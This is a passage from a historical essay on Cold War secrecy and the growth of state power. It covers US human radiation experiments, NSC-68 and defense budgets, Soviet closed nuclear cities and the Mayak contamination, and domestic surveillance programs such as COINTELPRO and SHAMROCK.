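The House committee found a similar problem with patents. Under a 1951 law, defense agencies could have private inventions kept secret during the emergency Truman had proclaimed because of the Korean War. The fighting stopped in 1953, but secrecy orders could continue under his proclamation without review until March 1979. The number of orders rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, and no court ever ruled on whether a particular order was appropriate.

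### The human radiation experiments

In November 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified several patients whom government-funded doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s. President Clinton appointed an advisory committee under the bioethicist Ruth Faden. In its final report, published in October 1995, the committee counted nearly 4,000 human radiation experiments that the federal government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small tracer doses that were unlikely to hurt anyone. Many subjects had not known they were part of an experiment.

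In one of the best-documented experiments, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, so that the government could set safety limits for workers who handled it. The patients could expect no medical benefit. The committee concluded that, with one exception, the patients had probably not known what the doctors were doing.

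Silence at first had a security reason, because plutonium was secret until Smyth's history made it public in August 1945. In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission nevertheless instructed staff to classify documents about human experiments if they might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits. This secrecy protected the commission from its own patients without providing any protection against the Soviet Union. Officials knew about consent, since the commission's general manager wrote rules that same year requiring doctors to obtain it. They could have asked the patients for it without revealing anything about how to build a bomb.

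### Did secrecy slow the spread of the bomb?

Wellerstein sets out the best defense of secrecy in his interview with D'Agostino, although he doubts it himself. Secrecy could add cost and delay to a bomb program and give diplomats more time, even though it may not stop a determined country. Even a small delay might be worth a great deal if it prevented one nuclear war. Mark and Scher add that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that nobody has credibly reported a terrorist group having one.

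That record could have other causes. Wellerstein finds that countries have rarely succeeded or failed in building nuclear weapons because of information that someone could write down. Expense, politics, treaties and sabotage mattered more. The Manhattan Project's budget helps explain why. By Ord's figures, the plants that made uranium and plutonium at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80 percent of the money, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, took 4 percent. A government with stolen plans would still have to build the plants and train people to run them. After 1954, the United States made both easier by helping other countries build reactors. It relied on safeguards to keep them from making weapons, and Quist reads this as implicitly accepting that some might make them anyway.

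The case for secrecy is stronger for the gas centrifuge, a spinning machine that separates the uranium needed for a bomb. Centrifuges are fairly cheap and easy to hide, and Ord writes that engineers needed only minor innovations to make them work after the war. In the 1960s the commission asked four American companies to stop private research on them, and all agreed. But Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges too. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor, took home designs and lists of suppliers that helped Pakistan build a bomb.

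In Shapin's review, Wellerstein says the government could abolish all nuclear secrecy tomorrow and the world "would not measurably become more dangerous". Khan's success suggests this goes too far, since detailed designs for the right machine can save a country years. His success supports guarding particular designs and components, but governments could do that without making all knowledge in a field secret as soon as it is produced.

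Secrecy rules tend to outlast their purpose because officials weigh each fact separately when deciding what to release. Publishing any one fact, such as the width of a nozzle, brings little benefit, and an official can always imagine a terrorist or hostile state using it. Waiting looks sensible each time, so the secrets pile up. Wellerstein thinks this secrecy discouraged public debate and left a very small group to decide how many nuclear weapons to build and how to use them. He says most Americans did not know how large the stockpile had become.

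## The permanent military establishment, 1947 to 1961

Congress put atomic information under civilian control in 1946, then settled most of how to organize the forces that would carry the bombs in the National Security Act, which became law on July 26, 1947. Until then the War and Navy Departments had reported to the president separately, and the country had raised large forces only for wars. According to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001*, defense took no more than 1.3 percent of national output in any year from 1922 to 1939.

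The National Security Act of 1947 placed a civilian secretary of defense over the Army, the Navy and a newly independent Air Force. It created the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Council and a National Security Resources Board, which was to plan the mobilization of industry and manpower (U.S. Air Force, *The National Security Act of 1947*). It also gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff, until then a wartime committee of senior officers, a permanent legal basis. In 1949 Congress gave the secretary more power and renamed his organization the Department of Defense. The Act remained the charter of the security establishment until Congress significantly altered it in 2004 (Carter 2017).

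For the first time in peacetime, officers, diplomats and intelligence officials had standing bodies in which to plan together for an undeclared war. Many members of Congress hoped the National Security Council would restrain Truman. According to *NSC-68* (Nitze and Drew, 1994), Truman suspected this and attended only 12 of the council's 51 meetings before the Korean War. Later presidents relied on the council's staff, partly because Congress had so little control over it.

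The Act did not make the military large. In 1948 Truman capped the next defense budget at $15 billion. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin that summer, Forrestal, the defense secretary, asked for $16.9 billion but did not persuade Truman. Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, promised to hold the budget to about $13 billion.

### NSC-68 and the Korean War

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 and the Communist victory in China led Truman to order a review of strategy in January 1950. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the drafting. His group finished the report, NSC-68, on April 7.

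The central argument of the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) was that the West needed strong conventional forces before its nuclear advantage faded. The United States still had many more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, and this inhibited Soviet aggression. But *NSC 68* estimated that by about 1954 the Soviet Union would have enough bombs and aircraft to do extensive damage to American cities. An American president might then hesitate to use nuclear weapons first, and the larger Soviet army in Europe would count for more. *NSC 68* considered continuing current policy, isolation, and war as alternatives to a build-up. It also favored putting off serious negotiation until the build-up was under way.

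Two of the government's leading Soviet specialists, Charles Bohlen and George Kennan, objected that the draft exaggerated Soviet ambitions. Bohlen thought Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, then about holding their satellites, and only after that about spreading communism. Nitze changed some of the wording but never satisfied them. The military estimates were also too high. American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with 175 combat-capable divisions, but later found that only a third were at full strength and another third had little more than a skeleton staff.

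NSC-68 is a clear case of securitization. The drafters wrote that "the cold war is in fact a real war" in which the free world's survival was at stake. They added that measures "covert or overt, violent or non-violent" that served to frustrate Soviet aims would not endanger the integrity of the American system, though such measures should not turn the peoples under Soviet rule against the United States. The American Yawp's *NSC-68 (1950)* reproduces this passage. But elsewhere the drafters repeated a 1948 warning against permanently damaging the economy and the country's fundamental values.

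Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, later said the report's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision. Nitze disputed this, saying they wrote it to inform the president. The planning records show that the staff also wanted outside citizens to restate its themes for the public in what they called "Hemingway sentences". The drafters thought a democracy needed enough information to form an intelligent opinion, yet the government kept the report secret until 1975.

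NSC-68 contained no budget. Nitze privately expected its program to need about $40 billion a year, roughly three times spending at the time, but Acheson wanted the government to choose its policy before arguing over the price. Truman sent the report back in April and asked what it would cost. Many officials opposed spending on that scale until North Korea invaded South Korea in late June.

In September an interagency committee estimated the cost at $35.3 billion for fiscal 1951, rising to $63.4 billion by 1953. These totals covered foreign aid, stockpiling and civil defense as well as the armed forces. Truman approved the report's conclusions on September 30. After China entered the war in November, the Joint Chiefs moved the deadline for the 1954 force goals up to mid-1952, and in December Truman declared the national emergency that kept patent secrecy orders in force until 1979.

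The committee wrote that the end of the fighting in Korea would not appreciably change its estimates for the build-up. It accepted that rearming might raise the risk of a world war for the first two or three years, because it thought the alternative was piecemeal defeat. Korea was good evidence that Moscow would back a local attack by an ally, but much weaker evidence that Soviet troops would march into West Germany, the danger that justified most of the money.

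| Fiscal year | Defense outlays | In 2001 dollars | Share of GDP | Active-duty troops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | $9.1 billion | $102 billion | 3.5% | – |
| 1950 | $13.7 billion | $147 billion | 5.0% | 1.46 million |
| 1953 | $52.8 billion | $446 billion | 14.2% | 3.56 million |
| 1960 | $48.1 billion | $332 billion | 9.3% | 2.48 million |

These figures come from the Congressional Research Service, whose series on troop numbers starts in 1950. Fiscal years then ended on June 30, so the 1950 row shows troop numbers almost exactly when the Korean War began. After the war, the United States kept about a million more people in uniform than it had before.

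### Nuclear weapons in place of soldiers

Eisenhower took office in January 1953 believing that the Cold War might last for decades and that spending at the Korean War rate would eventually damage the economy. His administration's New Look policy relied more on nuclear weapons and less on troops. An army division needs pay, food and training every year and can defend only one place at a time, while a bomber force needs far fewer people and can threaten retaliation for an attack almost anywhere. The policy went against one of the main arguments Nitze's group had made in NSC-68, that nuclear forces would lose their value as the Soviet arsenal grew.

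From 1953 to 1960 the number of troops fell by 30 percent and real defense spending by 26 percent, partly because of the armistice in Korea. The years from 1955 to 1960 are a better test of the New Look, because the wartime forces had mostly gone home by then. Troop numbers fell by another 16 percent in that period, but real spending fell by only about 8 percent. The New Look seems to have reduced manpower more than spending, since bombers, missiles and warheads were expensive. It also increased the risk that a small war would become a nuclear one.

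Some scholars conclude that nuclear weapons saved the United States from becoming a garrison state. The political scientist Stephen Krasner wrote that they let the country build "the world's most formidable military force even with a weak government". Defense took 37.9 percent of national output at the height of the Second World War and 14.2 percent at the peak of the Korean War.

Lasswell's reasoning helps explain this. He expected the bomber to militarize society because a long war would depend on every factory and every worker's morale. But a nuclear war might be over in days, long before new factories could affect the result. Civilians were in more danger than he had imagined, but the government needed less from them. Most only had to pay taxes, and a minority of young men had to serve in the military.

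The Soviet Union complicates this explanation because it also had nuclear weapons, yet it kept a huge army and a centrally planned economy. Nuclear weapons made a smaller mobilization possible, but a government still had to want one. The Soviet case can't show whether American politics would have restrained the state as effectively without the bomb.

### The farewell address

In his televised farewell address on January 17, 1961, Eisenhower said that 3.5 million people worked directly in the defense establishment and that the country spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in net income (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*). He thought a permanent arms industry was necessary, but he warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex".

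Eisenhower also warned that government research contracts might come to dominate the universities, and that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

Eisenhower's recommendations were general, and he proposed no law, agency or spending limit. He wanted "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry" to keep the military and its suppliers in line with peaceful goals, and he wanted officials to weigh each program against the rest of national life, including what the country would leave to its grandchildren. He called disarmament a continuing imperative and admitted his disappointment at how little he had achieved. Secrecy made it hard for citizens to be as knowledgeable as he asked, since they could not see the plans or the intelligence behind the budgets. The introduction to Eisenhower's *Farewell Address (1961)* at Teaching American History, a site for schools,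 notes that critics can also fault him for overlooking how his own reliance on nuclear weapons had contributed to the military-industrial complex.

### Hogan and Friedberg

Hogan and the political scientist Aaron Friedberg both describe a fight between people who wanted a stronger security state and people who feared one, but they differ over who won. Hogan argues that the builders of the national security state overcame the resistance, though they made compromises. The Claremont Review of Books quotes his list of the drawbacks: less federal money for housing and education, military influence in civilian affairs, an "increasingly imperial presidency", higher taxes, and persistent deficits. The government did often run deficits, but gross federal debt fell from 94 percent of GDP in 1950 to 56 percent in 1960, according to the official table *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and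 debt*.

Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, calls the view that the Cold War produced a monstrous state "incomplete and disproportionate". He agrees that the government grew, but argues that at each stage influential people proposed measures that would have demanded more of society, and they lost. They lost, he says, because the separation of powers gave opponents many chances to block a plan, and because interest groups could discredit a rival's proposal by calling it statist. Many senior officials also sincerely believed in limited government and restrained themselves. Friedberg acknowledges that some of the opponents were southern segregationists defending states' rights, and that others were isolationists whose victory, he thinks, might have been catastrophic.

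Taxes rose sharply at first. The official budget table shows federal receipts rising from 14.4 percent of GDP in 1950 to 19.0 percent in 1952. It also shows a surplus in 1951 and a deficit of only 1.7 percent of GDP in 1953, although Nitze later complained that the government had relied heavily on deficits to pay for rearmament. Resistance to higher taxes mainly limited how far they rose. In 1951 Congress gave Truman only a little over half of the $10 billion tax increase he had asked for. According to the budget office's *Introduction to the Historical Tables*, receipts then stayed between 15 and 20 percent of GDP for nearly sixty years. With receipts limited, spending on a bigger army had to compete with everything else the government did.

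The more demanding alternative to a selective draft was universal military training. Congress approved the idea in principle in 1951, at the height of the Korean War, but in March 1952 the House sent the detailed plan back to committee, and it never passed. The country kept the selective draft, which took only a minority of young men.

Industrial planning went furthest during the Korean War, but the United States never adopted a permanent plan for industry. The committee that estimated the cost of NSC-68 wanted new machinery to allocate scarce materials, with all the functions of the boards that had allocated them in the Second World War. Truman imposed controls on materials, wages and prices. Eisenhower lifted the wage and price controls within weeks of taking office and abolished the National Security Resources Board the same year.

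Weapons production moved from government arsenals to private companies. In the 1950s the Army still developed missiles at its own Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, while the Air Force hired contractors. The Air Force won control of the long-range missiles, and in 1960 the Army's rocket team moved to NASA, the civilian space agency. Nuclear warheads, on which the whole strategy depended, were a large exception. Friedberg's argument is weakest for these weapons because the government owned the plants that made them, although it paid companies and universities to run most of the plants.

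As with weapons production, the government paid universities and firms to do research instead of employing most of the scientists itself. This kept laboratories out of state ownership but made many of them depend on state money, which Eisenhower feared. Buying arms from private companies had a similar drawback, because it gave firms and shareholders an interest in larger budgets. State arsenals would have had their own supporters in Congress, so it is hard to say which system would have produced more pressure to spend.

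Cox (2001), reviewing Friedberg's book for the *Journal of American History*, remarks drily that the United States is once again the exception to a historical rule. A reviewer in the *Claremont Review of Books* admires the book but suggests that the restraints may have done harm, because heavier pressure on Moscow in the 1940s and 1950s might have ended the Cold War much sooner. The reviewer concedes that the Soviet system may have needed decades of attrition to break, and says little about how much that pressure would have raised the risk of nuclear war.

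The book's omissions are a more serious problem. Friedberg studies how the government obtained money, men, weapons, research and industrial capacity. He says he is not mainly concerned with the Cold War's effects on politics, law, education or culture, so his argument mostly leaves out secrecy, loyalty investigations and the abuses of the CIA and FBI. Admirers sometimes forget this. The government drafted men to fight in Korea and revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, yet Domin claims in a favorable review that it did not infringe on its citizens' political, personal or economic freedoms at all.

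The two scholars also use different baselines. Hogan emphasizes what Americans gave up, while Friedberg compares the state they got with the stronger one they might have had. Both can be right. Friedberg has shown that Americans could have given up more, but that leaves open whether they needed to give up as much as they did. He concedes that a much smaller military might have deterred Soviet leaders equally well if they were less willing to take risks than American planners feared.

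### Lasswell's signs in 1961

| Lasswell's sign | The United States in 1961 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Officers hold the highest posts and choose their successors | A retired general had been president, but voters elected him twice and then rejected his vice president, Richard Nixon | Absent |
| Plebiscites replace elections and the legislature fades | The 1960 election was among the closest in American history, and Congress had refused major military requests | Absent |
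| One party or none, with all organizations under the state | Two parties competed and churches, unions and firms ran themselves, though a 1954 law stripped the Communist Party of its legal rights | Absent, with an exception |
| The law compels people to work | No general duty to work, but a draft for young men | Partial |
| Rulers hold down consumption and use war scares | Officials asked for sacrifice in 1950 and promoted civil defense, but living standards rose through the decade | Partial |
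| Incomes converge while power concentrates | Incomes had become more equal in the 1940s, and the president had gained sole authority over nuclear attack | Partial |

Of the partial matches, the peacetime draft is weak evidence, because countries that nobody would call garrison states also had one. The concentration of nuclear authority is stronger evidence, because it gave one person a power that no earlier president had held.

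The loudest alarm in the 1960 campaign came from the opposition, whereas Lasswell had expected rulers to invent war scares. John F. Kennedy claimed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. Eisenhower doubted it, partly because of photographs from secret reconnaissance flights. He would not publish the photographs, so voters had to judge Kennedy's claim without the best evidence against it.

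## Soviet closed nuclear cities, 1946 to the present

The core of the Soviet nuclear weapons program lay in ten closed cities with controlled entry. No Soviet map showed them, whereas Americans could find Los Alamos on a map in 1960. *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) puts the cities' population at about 750,000 in the late 1990s. Moscow did not officially acknowledge them until 1992.

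### How the cities worked

On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership set up a Special Committee to build the bomb, chaired by Lavrenty Beria, head of the secret police, the NKVD. The police could supply money, materials, guards and prisoners from the Gulag labor camps. Construction of the first four closed cities began in 1946 and 1947, and six more followed by 1957. Officials referred to each city by the name of a real town some distance away, plus a postbox number. Physicists designed warheads at Arzamas-16, now Sarov. Chelyabinsk-40, later Chelyabinsk-65 and now Ozyorsk, housed the workers of the Mayak plutonium plant.

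Secrecy determined where Mayak was built. Planners first proposed a site near the Ufa River, where the plant would have needed cooling towers. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, quotes a November 1945 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, warned Beria that steam from the towers would reveal the plant. Kurchatov preferred Lake Kyzyltash, which could cool the reactors without towers and looked like many other lakes nearby. The precaution made military sense because only the United States had atomic bombs, and its bombers could attack a plant they could find.

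Prisoners from at least 15 of the 114 Gulag camps built the cities. More than 20,000 were working at Ozyorsk in late 1947 and about 10,000 at Sarov. To keep them from talking, the police avoided choosing prisoners with less than three years left to serve, and later sent the builders to finish their sentences in the remote Vorkuta camps. After their release they had to live in distant regions, until some were allowed to return to central Russia in 1955. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* quotes Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, who remembered Arzamas-16 as a "symbiosis" of a modern research institute and a large prison camp.

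Scientists and plant workers also lived behind fences. New residents promised in writing not to reveal anything that could help locate the city, including the names of nearby rivers. Censors read their mail, and residents could not telephone friends outside. At first they could leave only on business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency. From 1954 directors could let selected workers go away on holiday, but paid a bonus of half a month's salary to those who stayed. From 1957 all residents had passes for day trips. The habit of silence lasted longer. In Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*, Nadezhda Kutepova, who was born in Ozyorsk, recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s her parents told her to break off any conversation about where she came from.

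In exchange, residents had better housing, food and health care than people elsewhere in the country, as the Nuclear Museum describes. Bukharin thinks patriotism and fear of punishment also helped keep the secrets.

Secrecy sometimes made the work more dangerous. Mikhail Gladyshev ran the shop at Mayak that purified plutonium, and later wrote that he did not know how much plutonium was in the boxes he passed on. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction, so the people handling it need to know the amount. Workers also received very high doses of radiation. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*, a study of Ozyorsk, puts the average external dose at around 200 milligrays a year or higher until 1953, roughly ten times today's usual limit for radiation workers.

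### Waste in the Techa River

From 1949 to 1956, Mayak discharged liquid radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied drinking water to villages downstream. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023), in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, put the total at about 100 petabecquerels (one petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second). More than 30,000 people lived along the river between 1950 and 1961.

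Officials knew of the danger by August 1951, when they banned the use of river water in Metlino, seven kilometers from the plant. The other villages did not get wells until 1953 and 1954. By then most of the harm was probably done, since villagers took in about 95 percent of their strontium-90 in the first few years, starting in 1950. Strontium behaves like calcium in the body, so it collects in bone and irradiates the marrow for years. Officials evacuated Metlino in 1956 but never evacuated Muslyumovo, 78 kilometers downstream. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency counts around 20 evacuated villages.

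Even if the Soviet Union needed plutonium quickly, it did not have to put the waste in a river. Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State, had stored its most radioactive waste in tanks since 1944, though some later leaked. Soviet officials could also have dug wells in 1949 at little cost and ordered people to use them instead of the river, without revealing what Mayak made.

### The explosion of 1957

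Mayak later stored waste in tanks. On September 29, 1957, one tank exploded after its cooling failed. This became known as the Kyshtym accident, after a nearby town. Shishkina and colleagues estimate that 74 petabecquerels went into the atmosphere. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* gives 740, probably because that figure includes the material that fell close to the tank. The contamination stretched about 300 kilometers to the northeast.

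Officials evacuated the worst-hit villages within ten days, after residents had received external doses of 650 to 1,300 milligrays. People in villages 35 to 55 kilometers away waited up to 250 days. Nobody told the villagers why they had to leave. The explosion caused no immediate deaths, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, but the British-based Institution of Chemical Engineers says that about 270,000 people lived in the affected area.

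In April 1958 a Danish newspaper reported a catastrophic accident, but the story did not spread far. In the 1970s Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile, reconstructed the disaster, partly from Soviet papers on radioactive lakes that omitted the lakes' locations. American scientists thought he had probably mistaken rumors about smaller incidents for a large one. According to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), Soviet files later showed that he was much closer to the truth than the American scientists were. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

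Britain had a reactor fire at Windscale less than two weeks after the Kyshtym explosion. The British government kept the full report on its causes secret for thirty years, but within days it publicly banned milk from about 500 square kilometers of farmland. Although Windscale released far less radiation and its location was no secret, the British response suggests that a government could warn people about contaminated food without revealing its weapons designs. The Soviet argument for hiding Mayak's location also weakened over time. American analysts already had a name for the site, and in May 1960 Gary Powers flew a U-2 spy plane over it before a Soviet missile shot him down. Soviet officials kept the accident secret from their own citizens for another 29 years.

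### What the health studies found

The most useful evidence comes from villagers whom Russian and American researchers followed for decades. *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts* (Preston 2024) covers 47,950 people exposed to radiation from the Techa River, the 1957 explosion or both. Of these, 3,783 had died of solid cancers (cancers other than leukemia and similar blood diseases). The risk of such a death rose by about 6 percent for each 100 milligrays of radiation dose, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.8 to 10.7 percent.

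The average dose was 37 milligrays, so by rough arithmetic radiation caused about 80 of the 3,783 deaths, with an interval of about 25 to 145. In an earlier study of the river villages alone, *Solid Cancer Mortality in the Techa River Cohort (1950–2007)*, Schonfeld, Krestinina and colleagues (2013) attributed a similar share to radiation, about 50 of 2,303 solid cancer deaths, or 2 percent.

Leukemia shows a much stronger effect, as expected from strontium in bone. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* cites an analysis that linked 40 percent of 50 leukemia deaths to radiation. The estimated increase in leukemia risk per 100 milligrays fell from 65 percent in a 2005 study to 22 percent in a 2021 study, as researchers followed people for longer and revised their dose estimates upward (Krestinina 2024, *Stochastic Effects of Environmental Radiation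 Exposure*).

These numbers are far smaller than the death tolls that popular accounts sometimes give, but they are not a full count of the harm. About a third of Preston's cohort had moved away or could not be traced, and the cohort leaves out children born after the releases began. A count of cancer deaths also leaves out people who survived cancer or had other illnesses. Doctors reported chronic radiation sickness and more stillbirths in the upper Techa villages.

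The studies also changed what scientists know about slow exposure. *Radiation dose rate effects* compares the Techa villagers with survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan and finds a similar cancer risk per unit of dose, although the uncertainty is wide. Many scientists had expected a dose spread over years to do much less damage than the same dose received at once. This research depended on the openness of the 1990s. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that the US Department of Energy began funding it in 1994 and stopped after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

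### Physics, and Sakharov's dissent

The bomb also protected some Soviet scientists, the historian David Holloway argues in a 1994 article, "How the Bomb Saved Soviet Physics". In August 1948 Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and many geneticists lost their jobs. Some physicists and philosophers then prepared a conference for March 1949 that would have condemned relativity and quantum mechanics as contrary to Marxism. In Holloway's account, Beria asked Kurchatov whether these theories had to be abandoned, and Kurchatov answered that without them there would be no bomb. Stalin canceled the conference.

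Accounts of that conversation come from later recollections, so they can't show that the bomb was the only reason. But they fit what happened to genetics, which produced no weapon for Stalin and remained under Lysenko's influence until the mid-1960s. The protection had limits. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best physicists, complained about Beria's management, left the bomb project and lost his institute in 1946.

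Sakharov's work on weapons led him toward dissent. In the late 1950s he calculated that fallout from each megaton of atmospheric testing would eventually kill about 10,000 people. He opposed new tests in 1961, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The next year he failed to stop a test he thought pointless. In 1968 he wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. After it appeared abroad, officials barred him from secret work. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. His wife, Elena Bonner, helped found the Moscow group that monitored compliance with the Helsinki human rights commitments. In 1980 the government exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and kept him there until 1986.

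Like Oppenheimer in 1954, Sakharov lost his access to secrets after giving unwelcome advice. But Oppenheimer could still publish, travel and run an institute at Princeton. Sakharov's exile was a punishment for political speech and was not needed to protect weapons designs.

### Ozyorsk and Richland

In her 2013 book *Plutopia*, the historian Kate Brown compared Ozyorsk with Richland, the town where Hanford's workers lived. She argues that residents of both towns "gave up their civil and biological rights for consumer rights" (quoted in Carnegie Council, *Plutopia*, 2017). Well-paid permanent employees got good houses and schools, while temporary workers did much of the dirty work and lived elsewhere. Richland had no fence, and its residents could leave when they liked. But the federal government owned the houses, and the town had no elected government until 1958.

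Hanford's managers also kept their neighbors uninformed. In December 1949 they deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment related to detecting Soviet nuclear plants. The U.S. government did not publish the records of Hanford's early releases until 1986, three years before Moscow admitted the Kyshtym explosion.

*Nature*'s reviewer praised Brown's interviews with frontline workers and called the book meticulously researched, according to UMBC, her university at the time. Two of her claims need more caution. She says that each plant released two to four times as much radioactivity as Chernobyl, as Wilson Center's *Plutopia* reports. That figure must include decades of routine waste as well as accidents, since IChemE ranks the Kyshtym release below those of Chernobyl and Fukushima. Much of that waste went into the ground or into lakes and reached fewer people than a cloud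 would have. Interviews can show that people fell ill and that officials ignored them, but not that radiation made a particular person ill. The cohort studies are better evidence for the effects of radiation, and they attribute a fairly small share of cancer deaths to it.

The comparison also overstates how similar the two towns were. The Soviet site had 20,000 Gulag prisoners and Hanford had none, and Americans who disliked the rules could quit.

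### What the bomb added to Stalinism

Stalin's government had built the Gulag, the secret police and the internal passport system well before 1945. The camps that served the nuclear program held about 100,000 prisoners in 1950, under 4 percent of the Gulag's 2.7 million. The program therefore used forced labor on a large scale but did not create the forced labor system. It also relied less on prisoners after Stalin died and Beria's rivals had him shot in 1953, even though the arsenal kept growing.

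Building nuclear weapons produced radioactive waste and a need to guard plutonium and warhead designs in both the United States and the Soviet Union. Both countries also kept the resulting pollution secret, which suggests that weapons programs tend to produce such secrecy even under very different governments. But Soviet secrecy lasted longer and did more harm, because villagers had no free press, independent courts or contested elections they could use to force officials to answer.

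Fencing off whole towns is a mixed case. The United States also closed Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, but it opened Oak Ridge in 1949 and Los Alamos in 1957 and guarded the laboratories and plants instead. The Soviet Union could have done the same once it had its own deterrent. It relaxed the travel rules in the 1950s but kept the towns closed.

### The cities after 1991

All ten cities are still closed. By 1999 the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium had stopped producing for weapons, but the towns around them stayed fenced. Bukharin and colleagues found that residents mostly wanted this because they thought the fences kept out crime. By then residents had lost most of their privileges because the central supply system had collapsed. Government plans to convert the plants to civilian production had failed for lack of investment and business experience. Sarov still designs warheads,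 and its population of about 93,000 has hardly changed since 2010, while Ozyorsk's has fallen from about 82,000 to 75,000.

*The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies*, by Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, compares Soviet "science cities", which include open research towns as well as closed ones, with places that were similar when the government founded the cities. The science cities are now more innovative and productive, have more highly skilled workers and pay them more, despite deep cuts in state research money after 1991. CEPR's *Long-run effects of R&D place-based policies* adds that their municipal budgets are much like those of the matched towns, so higher local spending probably doesn't explain the difference. It suggests that skilled people stayed on and attracted others. *Innovation in Russia* also finds that regions with Soviet-founded science cities still produce more patents.

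This is evidence that concentrating scientists in one place can have lasting benefits, but not that closing the town helped. The comparison also can't show what the same scientists would have achieved in Moscow or Leningrad, where they could have worked with civilian industry and published more.

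## Domestic surveillance and its exposure, 1945 to 1978

Americans had the free press, courts and contested elections that the villagers near Mayak lacked, yet their government spent decades opening letters, copying telegrams and trying to wreck lawful political groups before the public found out. Most of the evidence comes from the Senate committee, chaired by Idaho Democrat Frank Church, that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.

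The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) distinguishes this secret work from earlier repression. The government prosecuted its critics under the Sedition Act of 1798 and locked up 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War, but it did so openly, so the victims knew who had harmed them and could go to court. But someone who lost a job because the FBI had written anonymously to his employer usually did not know the government was involved.

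### The loyalty program

The federal loyalty program was public. In March 1947 Truman ordered every federal agency to set up a board to judge its employees' loyalty. Belonging to a group that the attorney general considered subversive counted as evidence of disloyalty.

Truman had some reason to worry, because in autumn 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet intelligence, had told the FBI about spies in the State and Treasury Departments and the White House. Benson and Warner (1996) also attribute political motives to him in *Venona*, a collection of documents published by the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). Republicans had just won Congress after accusing Democrats of ignoring Communist infiltration, and he hoped to prevent a harsher law.

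The program rested on the president's authority over the federal workforce. The FBI checked names, and employees with doubtful records faced a hearing. They could bring a lawyer but usually could not learn who had informed on them. The government dismissed Dorothy Bailey on the word of informants unknown even to the board that heard her case. In 1951 the Supreme Court split four to four, which left her dismissal standing. Eisenhower replaced the program in 1953 with a broader test of whether employing someone was consistent with national security. In 1956 the Court limited such dismissals to sensitive jobs. By a common estimate, the government dismissed about 2,700 federal employees between 1947 and 1956, and another 12,000 resigned.

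Screening makes sense for people who handle codes or weapons designs. Truman's boards also judged postal clerks, who had few secrets to pass on.

### The secret programs

Congress had not clearly authorized any of the other main programs. The figures below come from the Church Committee, except the MINARET figure, which the NSA's director gave in 1975 testimony.

| Program | Legal basis | Targets and scale | End |
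|---|---|---|---|
| FBI COINTELPRO, 1956–71 | No statute; Hoover's own authority | Communists, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalists and the New Left | Hoover stopped it after a burglary exposed FBI files |
| CIA mail opening (HTLINGUAL), 1953–73 | None; the law forbade opening letters without a warrant | Nearly 250,000 letters, mainly to or from the Soviet Union; an index of almost 1.5 million names | The chief postal inspector threatened to withdraw his help |
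| CIA Operation CHAOS, 1967–73 | None; the CIA's charter barred it from internal security work | Antiwar, student and black activists; files on about 7,200 Americans; 300,000 names indexed | The CIA wound it down as the Vietnam War ended |
| NSA SHAMROCK, 1947–75 | None; a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies | Millions of private telegrams entering, leaving or crossing the country | The NSA stopped in May 1975, during the Senate inquiry |
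| NSA MINARET, 1967–73 | None; other agencies sent names without warrants | About 1,650 Americans whose names the NSA looked for in international messages | The attorney general objected |
| Army monitoring, mid-1960s to 1971 | A duty to help control riots, but no law allowing political files | About 100,000 Americans | A former officer exposed it |

Military codebreakers ran SHAMROCK at first, because the NSA was not created until 1952. In December 1947, Defense Secretary Forrestal assured the telegraph companies that the administration would protect them from prosecution.

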